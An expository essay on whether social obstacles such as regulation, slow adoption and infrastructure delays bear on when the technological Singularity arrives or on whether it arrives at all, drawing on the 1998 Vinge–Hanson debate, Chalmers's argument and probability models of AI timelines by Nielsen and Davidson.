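# Social obstacles and the Singularity: do they bear on when it comes or on whether it comes?

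## Four claims about the Singularity that are often run together

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change so fast and so deep that earlier expectations about human affairs stop holding. Most writers on the subject expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it, though a Singularity caused by enhanced human brains, or by brains copied into computers, would also fit the definition. The philosopher Thorstad describes the supposed event as a fundamental discontinuity in human history. He lists the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those who have defended the idea.

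Many objections to the Singularity are about society rather than machines. Firms adopt new tools slowly, regulators forbid things, voters resent change, and power stations take years to build. These points are all true to some degree, and people who raise them often conclude that the Singularity is a fantasy. Whether that follows depends on which claim they think its proponents are making, and there are at least four.

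### From Good to Vinge

The idea is older than the electronic computer. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration. The paper also repeats the better-known story of the mathematician John von Neumann, who is said to have remarked that ever faster technical progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history. In both versions, progress as a whole accelerates, and no particular invention is responsible.

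In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good asked what would follow from an "ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that outdoes every human being at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, each round making the next one faster or larger. He thought it more probable than not that this would happen in the twentieth century.

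Good's loop can be real without producing anything that people would call an explosion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compared the strong version of the loop with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a first improvement leads to ten in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the process keeps growing until it reaches some physical limit. But this ratio does not determine how long each round takes. If each round needs a new chip factory and takes five years, a ratio of 1.1 means that the number of improvements per round grows by about 2 per cent a year, which is slower than the world economy usually grows.

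Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its usual name. His 1993 paper, whose text circulates as *What is the Singularity?*, describes a point at which "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", perhaps "in the blink of an eye". Another version of the essay, *Technological Singularity*, gives his main reason for expecting such speed, which is an analogy. Natural selection tests designs by letting animals live or die, while people can test them in their heads thousands of times faster. Machines that ran these tests even faster would open a gap between themselves and us as wide as the one between us and the animals. The name has caused confusion because a singularity in mathematics is often a place where some quantity becomes infinite. Vinge later told his critics that he meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated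 description has to take over, not one where anything becomes infinite.

The economist Robin Hanson had brought those critics together. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he complained that conversations about the Singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough for anyone to examine it. In 1998 he asked 34 people for written comments on Vinge's concept. Thirteen responded, Vinge replied to them, and a two-week public debate followed in September on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped that technology would transform the human condition.

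Nick Bostrom's comment divided the concept into three claims. Verticality means that technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence means that minds far beyond the human level come into existence. Unpredictability means that nobody can foresee anything past a certain point. Bostrom observed that Vinge seemed to believe all three, but that it was unclear whether all three belonged to the definition. It was therefore unclear whether the first two without the third would count as a Singularity. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling. He thought the idea of Unpredictability was harmful, because people who believe that the future beyond some point is unknowable have no reason to try to steer towards a good one. Vinge partly conceded in his reply. He wrote that Verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, and he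 was content to defend a milder form of Unpredictability, in which progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than progress in the past.

### Whether, when and how fast

Bostrom's division concerns what the event would consist of. People who agree on that can still make quite different assertions about it:

- The near-term claim: the Singularity will arrive by a stated date.
- The eventual claim: the Singularity will arrive at some time, with no date given.
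- The possibility claim: nothing in physics, computation or the nature of intelligence rules the Singularity out, whether or not it ever happens.
- The speed claim: once under way, the change is sudden (weeks to a few years) and not spread over decades.

Among the first three claims, the implications run in only one direction. If the Singularity arrives by 2040, it arrives at some time, and if it arrives at some time, it is possible. The reverse does not follow. The speed claim describes how fast the change would happen if it came, so someone can accept it while believing that the Singularity will never come, just as an engineer can say that a dam will never break but that the valley would flood within an hour if it did.

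Someone who expects the Singularity in 2150 rejects every near-term claim with an earlier date but can accept the other claims. Someone who expects superhuman machines by 2040, followed by forty years of upheaval, rejects only the speed claim. The philosopher Max More held a view close to this in 1998. He had no doubt that human-level AI would come but expected its effects to spread gradually. A Singularity can be slow, because forty years of change can still be fast enough to upset the expectations of people who planned their lives beforehand, but a transformation spread over a thousand years would fall outside the definition.

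If the eventual claim is false, so is the near-term claim, but the Singularity could still be possible. Vinge imagined an analyst in 2050 who explains why it never happened by citing "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" (Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years). Murphy's Counterpoint states that the best achievable performance of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power then adds the same fixed amount to software performance, so exponential growth in hardware yields only linear improvement in software. In this scenario, large systems keep failing and engineers never learn to manage the complexity. Vinge did not present the law as true. Taken literally, it would not rule out the Singularity, because software would keep improving as long as hardware kept doubling. The analyst's explanation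 also has to assume that hardware growth ends or that people give up.

The possibility claim has fewer opponents. Fisher and Severini name the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, whom they read as holding that intelligence belongs to biology and no artefact can have it. Rejecting the possibility claim means rejecting the eventual and near-term claims too, but such a broad denial is hard to establish in full. Searle's best-known argument is about whether a computer understands anything, and a machine could redesign its successors and disrupt many human plans without understanding in his sense. An argument against non-biological minds also leaves the biological routes open. Fisher and Severini cite Bostrom's point that enhanced brains might still reach superintelligence, though more slowly, since neurons work tens of millions of times slower than transistors.

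The phrase "an argument against the Singularity as such" is ambiguous. It can mean an argument that the Singularity cannot happen, or an argument that it never will. A city of a million people on the floor of the Atlantic is physically possible, but there will very probably never be one, because nobody has a good enough reason to pay for it. Similarly, an opponent of the Singularity who points to cost, law or public hostility may have an argument that it never will happen. To show that it cannot happen, the opponent would need a premise about physics or minds, which facts about institutions do not supply.

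### The quarrel over timing in 1998

Hanson (1998) gave the clearest early statement of the difference between "eventually" and "soon" in *Singularity*, a post of 7 September, the second day of the public debate. He began with claims he believed most thoughtful people would accept. If substantial numbers of our descendants survive for another billion years and keep trying to improve their technology, it is hard to set limits on what they will accomplish. Superhuman AI may well appear in that time, and we may find it very difficult to picture the world that results. Vinge's view was radical, and had few supporters, because he expected superhuman AI within a few decades and a transformed world within a few years after that.

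Hanson called the whole difference "one of timing", but it involves two claims. "Within a few decades" is a near-term claim and "within a few years after that" is a speed claim, and evidence against one might not count against the other. The common ground he describes is only that superhuman AI "may well" follow if people survive and keep trying. Someone who expects humanity to die out or stop trying can accept this and still reject the eventual claim.

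In the same post Hanson attacked the speed claim. He read Vinge's analogy as a rule that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he found two periods that don't fit it. From a hundred thousand years ago until about a century ago, progress sped up enormously while human brains ran no faster. In the century since, it barely sped up, even though computers became vastly faster.

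A selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) contains fifteen posts from the debate. In one of them Hal Finney, a programmer, answered that there had been too little computing power so far to make a difference. He suggested comparing the total power of computers with the total brainpower of humanity, and expected computers to dominate in a few decades. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument, but calculated that the economy would even then double perhaps every two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's Singularity. It would still be very fast, at about 41 per cent growth a year, whereas an economy growing at 3 per cent takes about 23 years to double. The two men were disagreeing about whether such a world should be called a Singularity.

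Later work on growth supports the speed claim better than Vinge's analogy did, but it leaves the date uncertain. Sandberg (2009) reviewed definitions and models of the Singularity and found that even small increasing returns, where the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, tend to produce radical growth in such models. He also found that growth would probably become extremely rapid if minds could be copied like software. Suppose output Y grows according to dY/dt = aY^(1+e), where today's output is 1, a is the starting growth rate and e measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. If e is 0, growth is exponential. If e is above zero, output becomes infinite after 1/(a × e) years, though a real economy would hit a limit first. At a starting rate of 3 per cent, this takes about 67 years if e is 0.5 and about 333 years if e is 0.1, so only the first date could fall within the lifetime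 of people now alive.

Vinge replied to the list on 16 September and reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence "appears to be a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years, and its existence would bring forms of progress that are qualitatively harder to understand than those of the past. He left everything else open. For planning purposes, he distinguished three possibilities: no Singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. A takeoff is the passage from the first superhuman intelligence to a changed world. He thought a very hard takeoff was most likely, followed by no Singularity at all, with programmers failing to master complexity, and then by gentler routes such as machines that amplify human intelligence.

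Hanson gave up the same morning, writing "O.K. Uncle". It now seemed to him that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He thought Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen, but that these were not part of the concept and Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on them or defend them.

The complaint is half right. Without its date and speed, the concept is close to something almost everyone in the debate already accepted, and criticizing the date does not refute it. But Vinge had not removed all of its content. "Another few years" is a rough date, and the simulation analogy is an argument, though a weak one. He also agreed with Hanson that the timing was the provocative part. In his replies to the commentators, Vinge wrote that people had long speculated about superhuman intelligence arriving a million years off, when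 it was a comforting goal, and that it was unsettling to think it might happen in the near historical future.

### What the disputes turn on today

Fisher and Severini studied the same quarrel a quarter of a century later, when it had moved from a mailing list to the United Nations. They sort the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who do not. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but reach a different conclusion, while strong skeptics think such forecasts are not worth making. They find that the technical debate depends on three questions that nobody can settle by scientific proof: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, what time frames suit technological prediction, and what trajectory technology will follow.

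The question about possibility corresponds closely to the possibility claim. The question about time frames is about how much history a forecaster may use and how far ahead a forecast can reach, not about when advanced AI will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil draws his trend from the Big Bang onwards, while the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately stops his estimates of AI's effects ten years out. Acemoglu's caution is a reason to doubt anyone who confidently gives a date in the 2040s, but it isn't evidence that the Singularity will never come, because his estimates don't cover anything beyond ten years.

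Fisher and Severini argue that technology's trajectory depends on the balance between innovations and bottlenecks, which are slow or scarce steps that limit a whole process however much the other steps improve. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, it advances steadily. If innovations multiply faster, each one makes the next easier and the Singularity follows. The scheme is useful because it can treat economic and institutional obstacles the same way as technical ones. But it includes no measure of innovations or bottlenecks, so we can use it to classify forecasts but not to test them. Fisher and Severini add that the world need not stay in one of the three conditions.

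Fisher and Severini's account of Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis shows how a dispute can shift from one claim to another without either side noticing. Modis holds that growth under competition always follows an S-curve, steep in the middle and flat at the end, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle for an endless exponential. This seems to deny the claim that the Singularity will eventually happen. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves take to level off, which makes the dispute about dates. It is also hard to predict where a curve will level off. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini report that it has since passed 90 per cent in the United States.

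### Social obstacles

A social obstacle is anything in human behaviour, institutions, law or economic organisation that slows or blocks a technically feasible development. For example, a hospital owns software that reads scans reliably, but its insurer still insists that a radiologist sign every report. A company finishes building a data centre, then waits three years for permission to connect it to the grid. An office buys a program that would halve its paperwork, but the staff keep using the spreadsheet they know. In each case the technology works. If the software misread the scans, the obstacle would be technical. People who say that a technology "isn't ready" often don't say whether they mean a technical obstacle or a social one.

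Obstacles of this kind were already part of the debate in 1998. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. He had in mind breakdowns, interrupted supplies and an outraged majority on whom the fast-moving minority would still depend for its physical needs. Vinge was curious what form the resistance would take but doubted that the minority would stay dependent, since superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure. Finney foresaw a "social shear", with ideas leaving the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could implement, and that the rate at which people can absorb change had long limited growth.

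Hanson's remark can support either side. If slow absorption has always limited growth, it will probably limit the growth that AI brings. Yet growth sped up over the centuries despite that limit, so the limit alone does not rule out growth speeding up again.

How much a delay matters depends on the predicted date. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and as of October 2026 that period has not ended. A near-term claim dated 2030 now leaves about four years for everything that has to happen, and a three-year wait for a grid connection would use up most of them. The same wait would matter little for a claim dated 2060.

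## How evidence can lower the near-term probability and leave the eventual one unchanged

A delay can make a forecast for 2030 wrong without making the Singularity less likely to happen eventually. A little probability theory makes this precise and shows what people may conclude when a predicted date passes and nothing has happened.

### Two factors in every dated forecast

The probability that the Singularity arrives by some date T is the product of two numbers:

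P(by T) = P(ever) × P(by T, given that it ever happens)

P(ever) is the probability of the eventual claim. The other factor, which concerns only timing, is the share of possible futures with a Singularity in which the Singularity comes by T. Someone can revise either factor without changing the other.

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that the Singularity, if it is ever going to happen, has a constant hazard rate of 2 per cent a year. The chance of getting through t years without one is then e^(−0.02t). For 25 years this is 0.607, which leaves a 39 per cent chance that the Singularity comes within that time. (The formula spreads the risk evenly through each year. Multiplying 0.98 by itself 25 times gives 0.603.) If P(ever) is 80 per cent, the probability of a Singularity within 25 years is 0.80 × 0.39, or about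 31 per cent. Both inputs are only illustrations, since nobody has measured either.

Suppose a critic argues that regulators, cautious firms and slow construction will halve the hazard to 1 per cent a year. The 25-year probability falls to about 18 per cent, but P(ever) stays at 80 per cent, because an event with a steady 1 per cent hazard still happens eventually, given unlimited time. A different critic accepts the original hazard of 2 per cent a year but doubts that machines will ever be able to design better machines, and so cuts P(ever) to 45 per cent. The 25-year probability also falls to about 18 per cent in this case.

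| Probability of a Singularity | Original view (80% ever, 2% hazard) | Slower (80% ever, 1% hazard) | More doubtful (45% ever, 2% hazard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| within 25 years | 31% | 18% | 18% |
| within 50 years | 51% | 31% | 28% |
| within 100 years | 69% | 51% | 39% |
| within 200 years | 79% | 69% | 44% |
| ever | 80% | 80% | 45% |

The critics agree on the probability for the next 25 years but differ by 35 percentage points on the long-run probability. A reader who is told only "18 per cent by mid-century" can't tell which argument changed the estimate.

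Readers can mistake a low near-term forecast for a low eventual one. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and counts it only if it transforms the world. The estimate is so low because many uncertain events would all have to occur by 2043. The paper also forecasts "substantially higher likelihoods" after that year, which the title doesn't mention.

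Halving the hazard leaves P(ever) unchanged only if the hazard then stays at its new level. If it started at 2 per cent and kept halving every 25 years, P(ever) would drop from 80 to about 41 per cent, because the later years would add almost nothing. P(ever) would also fall if another event, such as a catastrophe that ended all research, could permanently prevent the Singularity.

### Late or never

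Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when a treatment cures some patients and only delays relapse in others. A patient who is still well when a study ends may belong to either group. *Estimand-based Inference in Presence of Long-Term Survivors* (2024) gives the usual formula, S(t) = S_a(t)(1 − η) + η, where S(t) is the share of all patients still well at time t, η is the cured share, and S_a(t) is the share still well among those who will eventually relapse. Here 1 − η corresponds to P(ever), and S_a(t) corresponds to e^(−0.02t) in the example.

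To estimate η and S_a separately, researchers have to follow patients long enough to see even the latest relapses. *Single-index mixture cure model under monotonicity constraints* (2022) explains that if they stop earlier, they cannot distinguish a cure from a relapse that would have come after the study. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) warns that short studies may overestimate the cured share, which means treating late relapses as if they would never happen. No standard length of follow-up is safe for every study, so analysts have to assess how much each one needs, according to *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026).

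A doctor with hundreds of patients can watch the relapses tail off and the curve flatten, which is a sign that the remaining patients are cured. Forecasters of the Singularity have only one human history to observe, so they have no such curve. Since the passing of time without a Singularity is little evidence on its own about P(ever), our estimate has to rest mostly on arguments about what machines, economies and governments can do.

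### What an empty quarter-century shows

It does tell us something. Each year without a Singularity rules out the futures in which one came that year, and the futures in which it never comes make up a larger share of those that remain. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence,

P(ever, given nothing by T) = (P(ever) − P(by T)) / (1 − P(by T))

If P(ever) starts at 80 per cent and the hazard is 2 per cent a year, 25 years without the event lower P(ever) to (0.80 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or about 71 per cent. At a hazard of 1 per cent, it falls only to about 76 per cent. At 10 per cent, it falls to about 25 per cent, because the event then had a 73 per cent probability of happening within the 25 years.

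So the more probability a forecaster gives to an early date, the more the eventual probability should fall if that date passes without the event. I. J. Good, for example, thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not in the twentieth century. If he had given it 50 per cent by 2000 and 80 per cent eventually (the second figure is invented), he should have lowered the eventual figure to 60 per cent when the century ended without one.

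Most people are unsure of the hazard as well. Suppose someone puts 40 per cent on a fast version, in which the Singularity has an annual hazard of 10 per cent, 40 per cent on a slow version with an annual hazard of 1 per cent, and 20 per cent on never. After 25 years without a Singularity, the fast version has fallen to about 6 per cent, while the slow version has risen to 57 and "never" to 37. A critic who concludes from a missed date that the Singularity will never happen overlooks the slow version.

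### When an obstacle is an excuse

If a forecaster accepts a large social obstacle, a failed date therefore lowers their confidence in the eventual claim less. After 25 years without a Singularity, P(ever) falls by four percentage points for a forecaster who assumes an annual hazard of 1 per cent, and by 55 points for one who assumes 10 per cent.

The slow forecaster can fairly leave her eventual probability unchanged as the years pass if she named the obstacle and its size beforehand, because doing so also put her at a disadvantage. She gave the event only 18 per cent within 25 years, so she couldn't use her forecast to argue that the matter was urgent, and if the Singularity had come in year five, her forecast would have looked worse than her bolder colleague's. The size matters as much as the name because "Regulation may cause delays" is compatible with a delay of two years or two hundred,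 so no passing date could count against it.

Blaming a social obstacle is an excuse if the forecaster raises it only after the predicted date has passed. Suppose a forecaster put nine tenths of her 80 per cent on the 10 per cent hazard and one tenth on the 1 per cent hazard, because she expected regulators not to interfere. After 25 years without a Singularity, she blames the regulators and gives the same 76 per cent probability of an eventual Singularity as the slow forecaster. Her original weights imply a probability of only about 38 per cent.

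An obstacle that the forecaster did not state in advance can still count if people can check it independently. Suppose governments unexpectedly ban the research for ten of the 25 years, and the ban stops all progress. Anyone can look up the law and count the years, without relying on the missing Singularity as proof. The Singularity then had only 15 years in which to happen, and at a hazard of 10 per cent P(ever) falls to about 47 per cent instead of 25. The forecaster's date was still wrong, which is a good reason to trust her next one less. But she can't infer the obstacle from the failure ("institutions must have been slower than we thought") and then use it to explain the failure away.

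### The letter in the desk

After a run of failures, some people conclude that what they are waiting for will never come, and others that it must be due. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, showed that both reactions are partly right. In their main example, you are looking for a letter. Your assistant puts your letters in your desk 80 per cent of the time and somewhere else the rest of the time. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. You open the drawers one by one and find nothing.

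Long-term hope is the probability that the letter is in the desk at all, and short-term hope is the probability that it is in the next drawer. With each empty drawer, long-term hope falls and short-term hope rises. They start at 80 and 10 per cent, and are 78 and 11 per cent after one empty drawer, 67 and 17 after four, and both 33 after seven. The reason is easier to see if we picture a desk with ten equally likely drawers, two of them locked. After seven empty drawers, three remain, and you can open only one.

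Falk and colleagues gave problems of this kind to 61 students, and none produced the right numbers. Only 12 gave answers in which long-term hope fell and short-term hope rose. In about two thirds of the answers, one of the two figures stayed constant. One student wrote: "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" When the researchers described the desk with two locked drawers, 18 of 54 new students got it right, but none of them solved an equivalent problem about waiting for a late bus.

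The same reasoning applies if the drawers are decades. Someone in 1950 might give superhuman AI an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, spread evenly over the eight decades. If it hasn't arrived by 2020, the chance for the last decade has risen from 10 to 33 per cent, even though the overall chance of arrival by 2030 has fallen from 80 to 33 per cent. Decades without superhuman AI are therefore compatible with growing alarm about the next ten years.

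The locked drawers stand for both "after 2030" and "never". If our forecaster had split the remaining 20 per cent equally between the two, then in 2020 she should give a third each to the 2020s, to some later date and to never. Her P(ever) has fallen from 90 to 67 per cent, while her probability of arrival by 2030 has fallen from 80 to 33 per cent.

Short-term hope rises only because each search leaves fewer drawers to try. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has tried and may reopen them. Her short-term and long-term hopes both fall with each failed search. A constant hazard has the same effect. If P(ever) is 80 per cent and the hazard is 2 per cent a year, the chance for the coming year starts at 1.6 per cent and falls to 1.4 per cent after 25 years without the event.

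Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, used a model of this second kind for AI. In their model, a yearly toss of a coin of unknown bias decides whether AI arrives, and they counted 56 tosses without success since the field's founding conference at Dartmouth in 1956. Such a run would have a probability of 0.3 per cent if the chance of AI were 10 per cent a year, but would be quite ordinary if the chance were 1 per cent. The record therefore counts heavily against arrival within a year or so, but hardly helps distinguish a wait of 200 years from one of two million.

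It is hard to say which picture suits AI research. Researchers remember most of what they have tried, so they are not much like the professor, but nobody knows how many approaches there are to try.

### Nielsen's three factors

All these calculations start from an assumed P(ever) or an assumed chance by some date. The physicist Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, asked which starting values a reasonable person could defend. He took 100 years as his horizon and divided the event into three steps:

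- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence until it is far beyond ours.
- C: this transforms the world so completely that a "post-human era" begins.

Since C requires B and B requires A, p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A), where p(C|B) is the probability of C given B.

Nielsen allowed 0.1 to 0.9 for p(A), the same for p(B|A), and 0.2 to 0.9 for p(C|B). He argued that anything more extreme would imply an insight into minds and machines that nobody yet has. He cited a 1960 experiment in which people who were certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.2 per cent, and multiplying the high ends gives just over 70 per cent. With the narrower ranges he thought moderate people would choose, the result is between about 1 and 50 per cent.

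A claim about the next hundred years is still near-term in the sense used here, even though a hundred years is a long time. Someone at the bottom of the moderate range might think the Singularity will almost certainly never come, or that it will take three centuries.

Several commenters on the post objected that the answer depends on how many steps one lists. If every uncertain step gets a probability range such as 0.1 to 0.9, a longer list produces a lower product. An anonymous commenter expanded the chain to nine conditions, some of them social. Somebody with the right software and hardware must have permission and a motive to combine them. Licences and copyright must not stop the machine from rewriting itself, and its owners must let it run for long enough. If each of the nine conditions has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, their product is between one in a billion and 39 per cent.

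Nielsen replied that the equation stays true however many steps we divide it into. Adding a step B′ between B and C changes nothing, because p(C|B) equals p(C|B′) × p(B′|B). People who assign low probabilities to the small steps also have to accept what those probabilities imply together. He pointed out that the nine-step chain implied that someone would work out how to build a human-level AI, but that there was a 99 per cent chance nobody would build one. Hardly any important technology has been withheld for long.

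Nielsen's algebra is correct, but the commenters rightly object to his ranges. If a range of 0.1 to 0.9 expresses ignorance about a whole step, the parts of that step cannot all have the same range. The anonymous commenter calculated that if p(A) is at least 0.1 and A has three equally likely parts, each part must have a probability of at least 0.46. Anyone who uses a long chain should therefore check the product of neighbouring steps as well as each step. Another commenter doubted that people can do this reliably. He thought they judge very small probabilities badly and that a long chain repeats the same bias many times, so a direct guess might be better.

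The chain may also omit some routes to a transformed world. One reader observed that software minds, which people could copy at will and run at high speed, might transform the world without step B. The three-factor product would then understate the chance of a transformation.

When a chain of probabilities has a deadline, a delay counts as a failure. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* includes disruption by regulation and by war, and assumes that both are more probable in a world on track for transformative AGI, which seems sensible. But a ban that lasted until 2050 would prevent transformative AGI by 2043 while only interrupting progress towards it. A long list of social hurdles can therefore bring the probability of meeting a deadline close to zero and barely change the probability of ever getting there, unless some of the hurdles are permanent.

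### Davidson's allowance for "impossible"

The fullest attempt to combine these pieces is Davidson's (2021) *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AGI, which he defines as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AGI is a likely precondition of the Singularity, but not the same thing. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

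Each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2) after n failures. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (Epoch AI, 2022) points out that, under this rule, the founders of the field would have had to give AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within one year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Davidson replaces the starting value of one half with a much smaller "first-trial probability", which he bases on how long other ambitious technologies took. If this probability is 1/300, the main version of his model puts the chance for the next year at 1/(300 + n) after n failures. After 64 failures that chance is 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4 per cent.

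In this form the model takes the eventual claim for granted: if the trials go on for ever, one of them succeeds. Davidson therefore adds the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, gives it some weight in 1956, and raises the weight with every year of failure. These are some of his results:

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, no weight on "impossible" | AGI by 2036, 20% initial weight | Weight on "impossible" by 2020 |
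|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

The last column again shows the effect of bold dates. Someone who had expected AGI to take centuries learns almost nothing from 64 years of failure, while someone who gave it one chance in ten in the first year should now think it is probably impossible. In the third column, oddly, greater optimism in 1956 leads to a lower forecast for 2036 once that optimism passes a certain point.

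Davidson finds such large shifts towards "impossible" implausible, and treats them as a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20. This comes close to choosing the probability so that failure cannot count as evidence of impossibility. He defends a low value on separate grounds, citing the record of other technologies, but he admits that the choice is highly subjective, and it affects his results more than any other input. A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* rejected the idea altogether, arguing that there was no clear-cut "first trial" and so no sensible probability to attach to it.

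The weight in the last column is also better described as weight on "never" than on "impossible". The only evidence in the calculation is a run of years without AGI, which fits a world where people could build AGI but never do just as well as one where physics forbids it. The weight therefore bears on whether AGI will eventually arrive and leaves open whether it is possible.

In his central estimate, Davidson gives "impossible" an initial weight of 10 per cent and also counts trials by research effort and computing power. He arrives at a probability of AGI of 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. If there is still no AGI by 2025, the figure for 2036 drops from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent. That year has since passed without a program that meets his definition. These two figures imply, by the formula for non-arrival, that he had given AGI about a 3.6 per cent chance of arriving by 2025. If his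 P(ever) had been 85 per cent, the same five years without AGI would have lowered it only to 84.4 per cent, even though they nearly halved the probability for 2036.

These figures are only a starting point, because Davidson deliberately leaves out everything that AI systems can do. But his method shows one way a social obstacle could enter such a calculation. When he counts each 1 per cent increase in the total research effort so far as a trial, anything that limits the number of researchers makes trials less frequent. In one example, the number of researchers grows by 4.3 per cent a year until 2100 and then stays constant. If no weight is given to the possibility that AGI is impossible, it is certain to arrive eventually, but there is a 41 per cent chance that it takes more than 1.2 million years.

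## Which obstacles bear on the date and which on the possibility

Social and technical obstacles can each affect either the date of the Singularity or its possibility. In Davidson's last example, a social obstacle, a limit on the number of researchers, could delay AGI by more than a million years without ruling it out. But a few social objections, if they are right, mean that the Singularity will never happen. Most technical objections turn out to concern the date.

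### Chalmers's argument and its proviso

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's reasoning as a chain of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where the chain breaks. He writes "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. There are three premises:

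1. Equivalence: absent defeaters, there will be AI within centuries.
2. Extension: absent defeaters, AI+ will follow within decades of AI.
3. Amplification: absent defeaters, AI++ will follow within decades of AI+.

It follows that there will be AI++ within centuries if there are no defeaters. Chalmers deliberately chose generous periods. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

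Chalmers supports the first premise with two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine whose parts follow laws, so people should eventually be able to reproduce its workings artificially, and a close enough copy would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it much faster. In a later reply to his commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that even if evolution hardly ever produced intelligence, we would still find ourselves on one of the few planets where it had.

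The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, so an AI that someone had written or trained would soon have a better successor. Other methods can't be extended in this way to produce greater intelligence. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. A more accurate copy of a brain wouldn't think better than the original either. Copied brains could only help indirectly, for instance by running fast and searching for a method that can be extended.

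Chalmers's third premise depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth is over a hundred times as intelligent as the system that started the series. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

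A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci paraphrased the proviso as "absent anything that may get in the way". On that reading, the argument's conclusion is only that there will be superintelligence unless something stops it. Chalmers's definition is stricter. If nobody can copy a brain, or if the gains from each generation dwindle to nothing, one of his premises is false, and he can't attribute the failure to a defeater. He admits that some cases are unclear. A shortage of resources, for example, might mean either that people can't use a capacity or that they never had it.

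He sorts everything that could prevent an intelligence explosion into three groups:

- Structural obstacles: no ability amplifies itself. Intelligence may have an upper limit near the human level, people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns may diminish.
- Correlation obstacles: some ability does amplify itself, such as programming, but the abilities that people care about, such as doing science or making peace, don't rise with it.
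- Manifestation obstacles: the capacity exists and nobody uses it. These are the defeaters. Some are situational (a war, a lack of energy or money) and others are motivational (people don't want to build such machines, or somebody stops them).

Objections about cautious firms, hostile voters and strict regulators belong in the last group when they concern building AI. Chalmers thinks this is the most serious of the three groups and that motivational defeaters are the most likely. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees that disinclination is the most likely defeater, but considers it "not very" likely because societies find it hard to resist technology and market forces.

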